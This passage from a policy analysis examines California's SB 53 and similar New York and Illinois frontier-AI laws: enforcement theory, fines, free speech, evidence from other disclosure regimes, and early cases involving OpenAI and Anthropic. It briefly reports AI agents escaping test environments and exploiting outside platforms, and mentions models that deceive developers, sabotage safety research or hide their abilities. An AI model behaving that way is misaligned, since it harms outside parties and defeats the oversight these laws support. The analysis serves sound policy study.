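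Procedural duties work only if the government can make companies plan seriously and carry out their plans. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company plans voluntarily if the payoff it expects, *E(M)*, exceeds the cost of planning, *C_p*. Once it has a plan and knows the actual payoff, *M*, it carries out the plan voluntarily if *M* is positive. What the government has to enforce depends on which of these conditions hold.

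| Planning pays for the company | Carrying out the plan pays | What the government has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness to show what the company found |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer thought the last case was probably the most common. Protecting model weights from ordinary thieves may be one of the easier cases, since the company would lose a valuable asset. Testing for biological misuse probably belongs in the last row, because the tests and safeguards cost money and most of the harm would fall on other people.

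SB 53 requires developers to make a plan and follow it. But Coglianese and Lazer warned that if a regulator cannot evaluate the planning, companies will probably produce plans that minimise their own costs, as the imaginary developer at the start of this section does. The meat programme had a similar weakness. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years.

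Only a small number of companies build frontier models, so a few experts could read every framework before it took effect, an advantage that food inspectors lacked. Advance approval is impractical when a regulator has too many sites for its resources, and the American chemical safety rules covered more than 15,000 facilities under one agency and 25,000 under another. Canada already approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States checks them afterwards. The theory supports letting developers write their own frameworks, but it doesn't explain why no state official has to approve them.

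### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described another way such laws can fail, in which the regulated organisations gradually define what compliance means. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she used a survey of 346 American organisations to study how employers responded to civil rights law. The law left the meaning of compliance unclear, governed procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. Employers adopted visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written policies against discrimination. These could lead to fairer treatment, especially where the new staff pushed for it, but an employer could also adopt them and go on hiring as before. In later work, including *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges came to treat these offices and policies as evidence of fairness without asking whether they worked.

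SB 53 has the same three features. Edelman's account suggests that it will produce published frameworks, safety committees and a growing profession of AI compliance staff, with very uneven effects on the models. The law is more likely to succeed if those staff have real influence and if officials and judges examine what companies do as well as what they write.

The two theories suggest different remedies. More skilled inspectors and larger penalties would solve much of the problem Coglianese and Lazer identified. They would do less to solve the one Edelman identified if inspectors judged each framework against other companies' frameworks. SB 53 makes that comparison tempting, because its findings describe voluntary frameworks as an "industry best practice" and one of the ten subjects a framework must cover is how the developer uses "industry-consensus best practices".

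A separate bill in Illinois would have made the problem much worse. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) in February. As introduced, the bill would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could gain this protection even if nobody had checked those documents. By contrast, the California and New York laws both state that their duties do not relieve anyone of obligations under other laws.

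### No required level of safety

The critics are right that SB 53 sets no safety standard. ARI argued that nothing in SB 53 would prevent a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

That example probably goes too far. The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page announcing that a company has no protocols arguably isn't a framework, so the attorney general could seek a penalty for failing to publish one. New York's wording is stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original RAISE Act, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.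 But a company could comply with both laws by describing weak protocols in detail.

Defenders reply that nobody yet knows what level of safety to require or how to measure it. ARI partly accepts this in its own proposals. It wanted a federal agency to have the power to set standards, and suggested that the agency could draw on the best practices that emerge from companies' commitments. On that view, disclosure informs later standards, and SB 53's main fault is that it gives no agency the job of writing them. ARI also acknowledged that California's legislature is active enough to update its law, whereas Congress can take years. This part of its argument is therefore stronger against copying SB 53 at the federal level than against the law in California.

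Courts might supply a standard instead. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argues that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as an "industry standard" or "reasonable care" in AI development. A developer that skipped a test its competitors all describe would then have to explain why.

Edelman's work suggests a danger in this reply, because if every framework is weak, a court that relies on common practice will approve weak safeguards. American courts do not have to defer to an industry in this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though such radios were not yet standard equipment. But such lawsuits usually come after somebody has been harmed, which is a serious drawback when the harm is a catastrophe.

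### Promises that a company can rewrite

ARI observed that a company can drop a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". SB 53 may make this even easier than ARI suggested, because it allows developers 30 days to publish a change. A developer whose model failed a test could loosen its threshold, release the model the next day and publish the new framework almost a month later.

The attorney general would have two good arguments against such a company. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it, which suggests that the published version is binding. Leaving an old promise online while breaking it could also be a materially misleading statement about compliance. However, neither argument would prevent a company from announcing a weaker policy before releasing the model.

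Defenders of the law answer that a large developer can no longer quietly ignore its own policy, because its published promises are enforceable. The change matters most for companies that disclosed little before. A Lawfare article contrasts xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing, with Anthropic, which already published detailed documents.

#### Whether enforcement leads companies to promise less

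Enforceability might also make companies more cautious about what they promise. Coglianese and Lazer gave an example. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, before subtracting its cost. Now add a 10% chance that it will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, which the government will force the company to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The average falls to a loss of $100,000, so the company would rather not do the study. If it does, it has a reason to hide what it finds.

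Under SB 53, a large developer cannot avoid writing a framework, but it can make the promises in it vaguer. A hypothetical example shows how strong the temptation to do so might be. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue is considering a promise to delay any model that fails a certain test. It sees a 10% chance that keeping the promise will cost it $100 million in lost sales. Breaking the promise would cost it $20 million through damage to its reputation, plus any fine. If it has to choose between them, the company will take the cheaper option.

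| Fine for breaking the promise | Cost of breaking it | Cheaper option | Average cost of making the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | Break it | $2 million |
| $1 million, California's maximum | $21 million | Break it | $2.1 million |
| $1.5 billion, 3% of revenue | $1.52 billion | Keep it | $10 million |

California's fine gives the company only slightly more reason not to make the promise, but the company would still break it when keeping it became expensive. A fine of 3% of revenue would get the company to keep the promise, but making it would cost about five times as much, so the company might never make it. Lawmakers who let companies choose what to promise therefore face a trade-off between getting strong promises and getting companies to keep them. The EU's approach avoids part of this problem because developers that follow its Code have to include certain commitments.

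The example assumes that a fine is the only legal consequence of breaking a promise. A breach could also help plaintiffs in a lawsuit, which would make promises both more binding and more costly.

Companies' conduct so far is consistent with this worry but doesn't confirm it. About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and other leading developers have weakened theirs too. The law may have contributed, but the reasons Anthropic gave, unreliable tests and competition, seem enough to explain its decision.

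### Claims that nobody checks

ARI warned that California may enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious cases" without required third-party verification. This weakness is hard to avoid, as Coglianese and Lazer explained, because management-based rules rely on a company's special knowledge to find hazards that an inspector would miss. The company can also leave those hazards out of its plan, because nobody else is likely to notice. For example, a developer may be the only organisation able to discover a strange behaviour in its unreleased model.

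Employees are the main exception, and defenders argue that SB 53 gives them a standard they can cite. An engineer who says that a model is too dangerous to release may face colleagues who honestly disagree. The engineer can much more easily show that the company skipped a test its framework required. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits from 2028.

This reply depends on how specific the framework is. If a company promises to finish a named test before release, an employee can easily see whether it did, but whether the company did "appropriate testing" is a matter of judgement. A company that writes its framework vaguely to protect itself from the attorney general therefore also makes its employees' reports less useful.

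It also depends on where the employee works:

- In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation, and courts can issue orders and award attorney's fees, according to Wilson Sonsini.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* protects similar reports but creates no private right to sue, so an employee would need to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.
- The article that New York added to its business law has no section on whistleblowers, which leaves employees with whatever protection general employment law provides.

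### Readers able to act on a disclosure

Disclosure can change what a company does only if someone reads the documents, understands them and has some power over the company. Most customers don't meet all three conditions. A hospital choosing a chatbot has good reason to ask whether the chatbot's medical advice is accurate. It has much less reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen, because the hospital would bear only a tiny part of that harm. People have more reason to act on nutrition labels because they eat the food themselves. Customer pressure is therefore likely to be weakest for the catastrophic risks that these laws cover.

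The most important readers of developers' documents are officials, legislators, judges, employees and perhaps investors. ARI doubted that officials could act even if they understood the danger. It complained that SB 53 has no emergency mechanism, so a government that learned of an imminent catastrophe from these documents would have to rely on powers under other laws.

Defenders reply that disclosure lets experts compare companies, because every large developer now has to address the same ten subjects. A missing or evasive answer stands out more when competitors have answered fully. They add that disclosure can also lead to better rules, since all three laws provide for officials to recommend changes to legislators. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that the value of SB 53 will depend on its execution and on whether California keeps its definition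 of "frontier" up to date.

Both replies work only if governments can afford expert readers. New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their offices can hire specialists without taking money from other public services. SB 53 has no such charge, so the newer laws are clearly better designed on this point.

### What the fines amount to

Legislators in California and New York cut the penalties before their laws took effect. California reduced its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047. New York originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that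 the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, and Illinois adopted the same limits. For developers of general-purpose models, the EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The table compares these limits for two companies. The smaller one has just over $500 million in annual revenue, barely enough to face the full duties in the US states.

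| Maximum fine | Company with just over $500 million | Company with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California, each violation: $1 million | 0.2% of revenue, or about 18 hours' worth | 0.002%, or about 10 minutes' worth |
| New York and Illinois, first violation: $1 million | 0.2%, or about 18 hours' worth | 0.002%, or about 10 minutes' worth |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation: $3 million | 0.6%, or about 2 days' worth | 0.006%, or about half an hour's worth |
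| EU: €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million, slightly more than 3% while a euro is worth more than a dollar | $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' worth |

A few fines could hurt the smaller company, but no realistic number of state fines would trouble the larger one. For the larger company, one maximum EU fine would equal 1,500 maximum fines in California or 501 in New York. The original state limits wouldn't have solved this problem, since even $30 million is only 0.06% of $50 billion. The main weakness of the state limits is that they are fixed, while the EU's limit grows with the company.

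The totals also depend on what counts as a violation, which the penalty clauses do not define. If each day without a framework were a separate violation, a year's delay could cost $365 million in California. That reading is less likely in Illinois, where the act has a separate daily penalty of $1,000 for developers that fail to file a disclosure statement. If legislators had wanted the main penalty to grow daily, they could have used the same wording. A company that used the same framework in all three states and broke one promise in it might also face penalties in each, totaling up to $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one.

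The deterrent is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If California has a 20% chance of discovering a violation, the maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of only $200,000. Paying for better detection could raise the expected cost to $1 million at most, which is still negligible for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

State fines therefore matter to the largest developers mainly for their possible consequences. A finding that a company broke its own safety framework could damage its reputation and encourage other lawsuits. New York's original law also let the attorney general ask a court for orders against a violator, but the new penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, provides only for monetary penalties. In California, the attorney general might be able to obtain such orders through the Unfair Competition Law, which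 he relied on in his case against OpenAI.

Business groups made the opposite complaint. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation and the state to concentrate on material failures. But $1 million is the maximum, and the amount has to depend on severity, so a minor mistake should cost far less. A correction period would be reasonable for a missing web page but harmful for incident reports, because a company could miss the 15-day deadline and report only if it was caught.

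### Cost, free speech and the patchwork

Other critics think that even these duties go too far. The evidence on cost is mostly indirect. Anthropic told California's legislature that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which includes yearly audits. Companies that expected a heavy burden would probably have opposed it.

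Large companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more, so their approval doesn't settle the question. That motive is less likely here because the revenue threshold spares start-ups most of the work. The extra cost falls mainly on large developers that disclosed little before, and changing their behaviour is one of the aims of the law.

Disclosure can also reveal a company's secrets. The trade associations argued that developers should be exempt from publishing sensitive information, rather than having to justify each redaction. But with such an exemption, readers could not tell whether a company had left something out, and developers would have an easy excuse for omitting embarrassing test results.

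Some sceptics, including the investor Martin Casado, consider the risks too speculative to justify new rules. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws define. But the absence of past disasters is weak evidence about a technology that changes this quickly. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that developers can lose control of their agents, although the damage was far below the legal threshold. The sceptics' better argument is that documenting hypothetical disasters takes safety staff's time away from scams, sexual images made without consent and other harms that already occur.

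#### Compelled speech

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to rules that require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. A model's release date clearly fits that description, but a company's view of whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe may not, since experts disagree about such risks.

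This problem has already arisen in two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments went to the state, not the public, so confidentiality may not protect a reporting law from this kind of challenge.

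California could answer that both cases concerned companies' opinions about lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns physical danger and property damage from a product. It could add that developers choose the content of their own frameworks and face no penalty for reasonable statements made in good faith. These substantial differences put SB 53 in a stronger position than the two earlier laws. But a legislature that answered the procedural objection by demanding more opinions from developers, such as a public explanation of why each model is safe enough, would increase the constitutional risk. A duty to protect model weights would carry less of that risk because it regulates conduct rather than speech.

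#### Three similar laws

Levi and colleagues complained about a patchwork of state laws. Even Anthropic said it would prefer federal rules to a "patchwork of state regulations", though it did not want to wait for agreement in Washington. But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework".

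For now, the similarities matter more. A company can write one framework detailed enough for New York, report every critical safety incident within 72 hours, and satisfy most of the requirements the three states share. The remaining differences are mostly administrative. For example, a large developer has to renew its disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, which is a minor burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection would become much stronger if more states passed laws with different definitions of a frontier model or a catastrophic risk, because a developer might then need a separate assessment for each state.

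## Evidence on whether disclosure and reporting reduce harm

The AI laws are too new to have produced much evidence. But governments have required disclosure and incident reports in other fields for decades, and researchers have compared places, companies and years with and without such rules.

### Factory pollution

In 1986 Congress required American factories to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released every year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases of the originally listed chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, although the law did not require any factory to release less.

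Investors seem to have been part of the reason. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that 436 companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first published the data. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies with the largest share price falls later cut their reported releases more than others in their industries. A weakness of this second finding is that companies with unusually high pollution also had the most room to cut it.

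It is much harder to say how much of the overall decline the inventory caused. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and nobody had collected comparable data before it. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

Some of the reported decline may not have happened, because the factories estimated their own releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' figures with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the readings. It also checked how often each digit came first in the reported numbers, a common test for invented data. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, looked suspicious.

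Factories could also drop out of the data legally. They had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount, so a factory just below the limit could keep polluting without reporting it. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, which nobody has shown, a reported fall of 50% could be a real fall of as little as 30%.

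### Drinking water

A study of water suppliers has a better design. In the late 1990s, federal rules began to require suppliers to report each year on contaminants, and those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report to their customers. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and used the smaller ones as a comparison group. Mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

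The study covers only one state, and something else may have changed for large suppliers at the same time. Still, it is some of the best evidence that disclosure can work even when customers cannot switch suppliers, since households rarely have a choice of water supplier. They can still complain, and violations are easy to complain about because the law sets a limit for each contaminant.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

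In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the fact that cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times. Inspection scores rose, and customers started to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, and for years this was a favourite example of disclosure preventing harm.

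Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) overturned the result on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They extended and corrected the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Admissions therefore fell afterwards regardless of grading, and the original method detected the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Daniel Ho was later a senior adviser on the California Report by Bommasani and colleagues.

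The reanalysis removes the main evidence that restaurant grades prevented illness, though it doesn't show that grades are useless. The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence, because an inspector who knows that 89 points means a B may be tempted to award one more point. If California someday reports that AI frameworks have become longer and more detailed, that will likewise be only weak evidence of reduced harm.

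### Compulsory planning

The closest precedent for a duty to write a safety framework is a group of state laws from around 1990 that made factories plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. The factories generally did not have to meet a particular target. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 factories to compare those in the 14 states that adopted such laws with those elsewhere. The laws cut reported releases by roughly 30%, and factories covered by them were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

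This is encouraging for SB 53 because it suggests that planning can change what companies do even if they write the plans themselves. But the effect was no longer detectable after about six years, perhaps because factories had already made the cheap improvements. The study also relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, which has the problems of self-reported data, and states that passed planning laws may have differed from the others in ways the data don't show. A factory often saves money by wasting less of a chemical it has paid for, whereas an AI developer rarely saves money by testing longer for biological misuse.

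### Incident reports in aviation and medicine

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The US government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

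The system has collected well over a million reports and sends out warnings based on them. But nobody has isolated its effect on crashes, because aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same decades. The reports also cannot be used to measure how common a problem is, because they are voluntary.

Researchers know more about what makes people report than about whether reporting reduces harm. Denmark introduced confidential, penalty-free reporting for aviation in 2001, and reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The increase shows that most incidents had previously gone unreported, but it does not show how many accidents the new reports prevented.

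Medical reporting systems often miss most of the harm they are meant to record. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that, at the median, 94% of side effects went unreported. The studies used different methods, so the exact figure means little, but few of them found good reporting. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' records with hospitals' internal incident reports and found that the reports covered only about 14% of harmful events. Staff often did not recognise an event as one they were supposed to report, and fear was not the main explanation.

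Even a few reports can prevent harm if someone is ready to investigate them. By July 1999, US officials had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies given a new rotavirus vaccine, out of about 1.5 million doses. They suspended use of the vaccine, follow-up studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the product. The officials could act on so few reports because they knew roughly how often the condition occurs in unvaccinated babies. There is no such baseline for AI agents that escape from their test environments.

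Publication can also backfire. New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. It found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients, who were less likely to die and worsen their published rates, and that sicker patients did worse. A developer that must publish its test results could similarly favour the tests its models are likely to pass.

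### What the successful programmes had in common

The programmes that worked best gave people a measure they could compare. Pounds of a chemical are a crude measure, since a pound of one may be far more toxic than a pound of another, but investors could use them to rank companies. SB 53 requires large developers to address the same ten subjects but gives readers no common unit, so the resulting documents are harder to compare.

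In each success, the information also reached people with some power over the discloser, such as shareholders or a vaccine regulator. Investors may be the most promising audience for AI disclosures, because several leading developers depend on large amounts of outside capital. But chemical company shareholders expected pollution to bring lawsuits and clean-up costs, and it is much less clear how liable an AI company would be for a catastrophe.

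Protection mattered mainly for incident reports. Aviation reporting systems protect the individual who made the mistake, whereas SB 53 gives companies confidentiality but not immunity, and few of their employees qualify for its whistleblower protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that limited eligibility. The hospital evidence suggests that protection is not enough if staff cannot tell which events to report, and SB 53's four-part definition of a critical safety incident is difficult even for lawyers.

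These common features come from a few cases that researchers chose partly because they were interesting, so the features are a reasonable guide but have not been tested.

### The first year of SB 53

Some of the leading developers had documents ready when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for the law in December 2025 and kept it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it continued to describe as voluntary. The dispute over OpenAI's compliance concerned its existing safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI said in February that it was confident it complied. California has no official register of covered companies against which to count missing frameworks.

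Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy, which may limit what California can enforce. If only the framework is binding, a company can put its modest promises there and its ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. California could argue that any published account of how a company manages catastrophic risk is part of its framework, but no court has decided the question.

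The amount of detail varies a great deal. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of the more detailed disclosures, runs to 186 pages. According to a security blogger's analysis, also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the company had volunteered much that was new, including some alarming facts. Another developer that reads about the gap can check its own classifiers, which is the kind of shared learning the laws are meant to encourage. But SB 53 requires only a summary of risk assessments with each new model, so little of this disclosure can be credited to the law.

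The state has said very little about the incident reports it has received. The reports are confidential, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The governor's advisers want wider incident reporting, which suggests that the present rule does not already capture these events.

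Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie Endowment paper by Ziosi and co-authors, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. This is one sign that the state is building expertise. The paper describes the law as an experiment that could supply evidence for federal policy. The experiment would be more useful if the state published enough information for others to analyse.

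No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, and the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. The lack of known penalties could mean that companies are complying, that violations are hard to detect, or that a maximum fine of $1 million is too small to justify a court case.

### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

The law's first public test came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release violated OpenAI's framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

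OpenAI treated GPT‑5.3‑Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, high cybersecurity risk calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

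OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that its internal safety advisers agreed. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model.

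The Midas Project objected to both parts of the reply. An earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks by itself, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous.

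The criticism about timing is the most convincing. A company that explains what its rule means in the same document that announces a release has, in effect, interpreted the rule after seeing the result. It is less certain that this is illegal. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and OpenAI could point to its test results and its published explanation. The framework's ambiguity makes it a poor guide for the public and also makes the company harder to prosecute.

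The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding was known by early December. The case shows that disclosure can expose a possible breach quickly, because the Midas Project could compare two documents that OpenAI had published. But the group found the possible breach only after the model's release, and only because OpenAI was frank about the "High" rating. If OpenAI had rated the model lower, the group would have had nothing to compare.

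### METR's check on Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can learn much more when a company shows them the evidence behind its claims. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a model as meeting the threshold if AI assistance doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Faster improvement leaves testers and governments less time to react to each new model. According to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had revised the threshold since its previous report.

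In that report, published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that describing the result as about two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out both versions.

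METR published its own estimates in November. The table combines figures from Brinsa and from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of these figures are about benchmark scores, while others are about research as a whole.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
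| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private report, as calculated by METR | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

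Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its central estimate, so a ban on false statements would probably not have caught it. But readers who saw "not yet by a factor of 2" could not know whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97, which is just below the threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

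METR could reach this view because it saw results for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. That argument no longer works when the internal models are included.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a mistake that few readers of a public summary could have found.

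#### How independent the check was

METR spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and conducting about fifteen interviews. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work, and controlled its own methods and conclusions. The terms had improved since an earlier METR review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in that earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could veto its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

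But Anthropic still decided what the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could worsen the competition that makes careful testing harder. The redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

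#### What happened next

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an IPO filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR may have influenced the decision, but an earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and securities law gives companies strong reasons not to understate such matters to investors.

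METR's review made Anthropic's disclosure more informative, which helps any legislator who relies on it, but nobody has shown that it made a model safer. SB 53 did not require the review. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and can decline to do so next time.

### Effects that can and cannot be measured

In other fields, researchers have measured changes in reported pollution, water violations, inspection scores and the number of incident reports. For frontier AI, they can so far observe what companies publish and some of the errors outsiders find in it. No study has measured an effect of SB 53 on the probability or severity of harm from AI, and researchers cannot yet directly measure its effect on catastrophes.

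Even if a law were very effective, a decade without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence that it worked. Suppose the law halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of avoiding one for ten years is then about 82% without the law (0.98^10) and 90% with it (0.99^10). Someone who began 50% confident that the law worked should be only about 53% confident after ten years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would not settle whether the law worked either, since one could still happen under an effective law.

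There is no convincing comparison group for testing whether these laws reduce harm. Leading developers sell the same models throughout the United States, so a framework written for California also affects users in Texas. Bennear and Olmstead could compare hundreds of water suppliers above and below a size limit, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and the few below SB 53's revenue threshold differ from OpenAI or Google in almost every other way.

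Using counts of reported incidents instead could mislead in either direction. A rise in reports to California in 2027 may mean that agents are escaping more often or that companies have started to look for escapes, as with the Danish controllers. If there are no reports, the definition of an incident may be too narrow.

Better measures would be the time between an incident and its discovery, and the share of incidents that developers discover before the victims do. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim found out before the developer. If developers increasingly caught such incidents themselves, within hours, that would be evidence of earlier detection. SB 53 does not require developers to report either figure.

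## Adding audits, state standards and shutdown powers

California does not require large developers to let outsiders check their claims, as Anthropic did with METR, and it sets no level of safety that their models must meet. Legislators and officials have started to address both gaps. Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement in July 2026, and California passed two laws in September on the organisations that do these checks. In November, a California agency recommended that the state set its own safety standards and gain the power to shut models down.

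Most of the stronger measures are still proposals. The table separates disclosure from verification, where an independent party checks a company's claims, and from substantive duties, which require a level of safety or prohibit a dangerous act.

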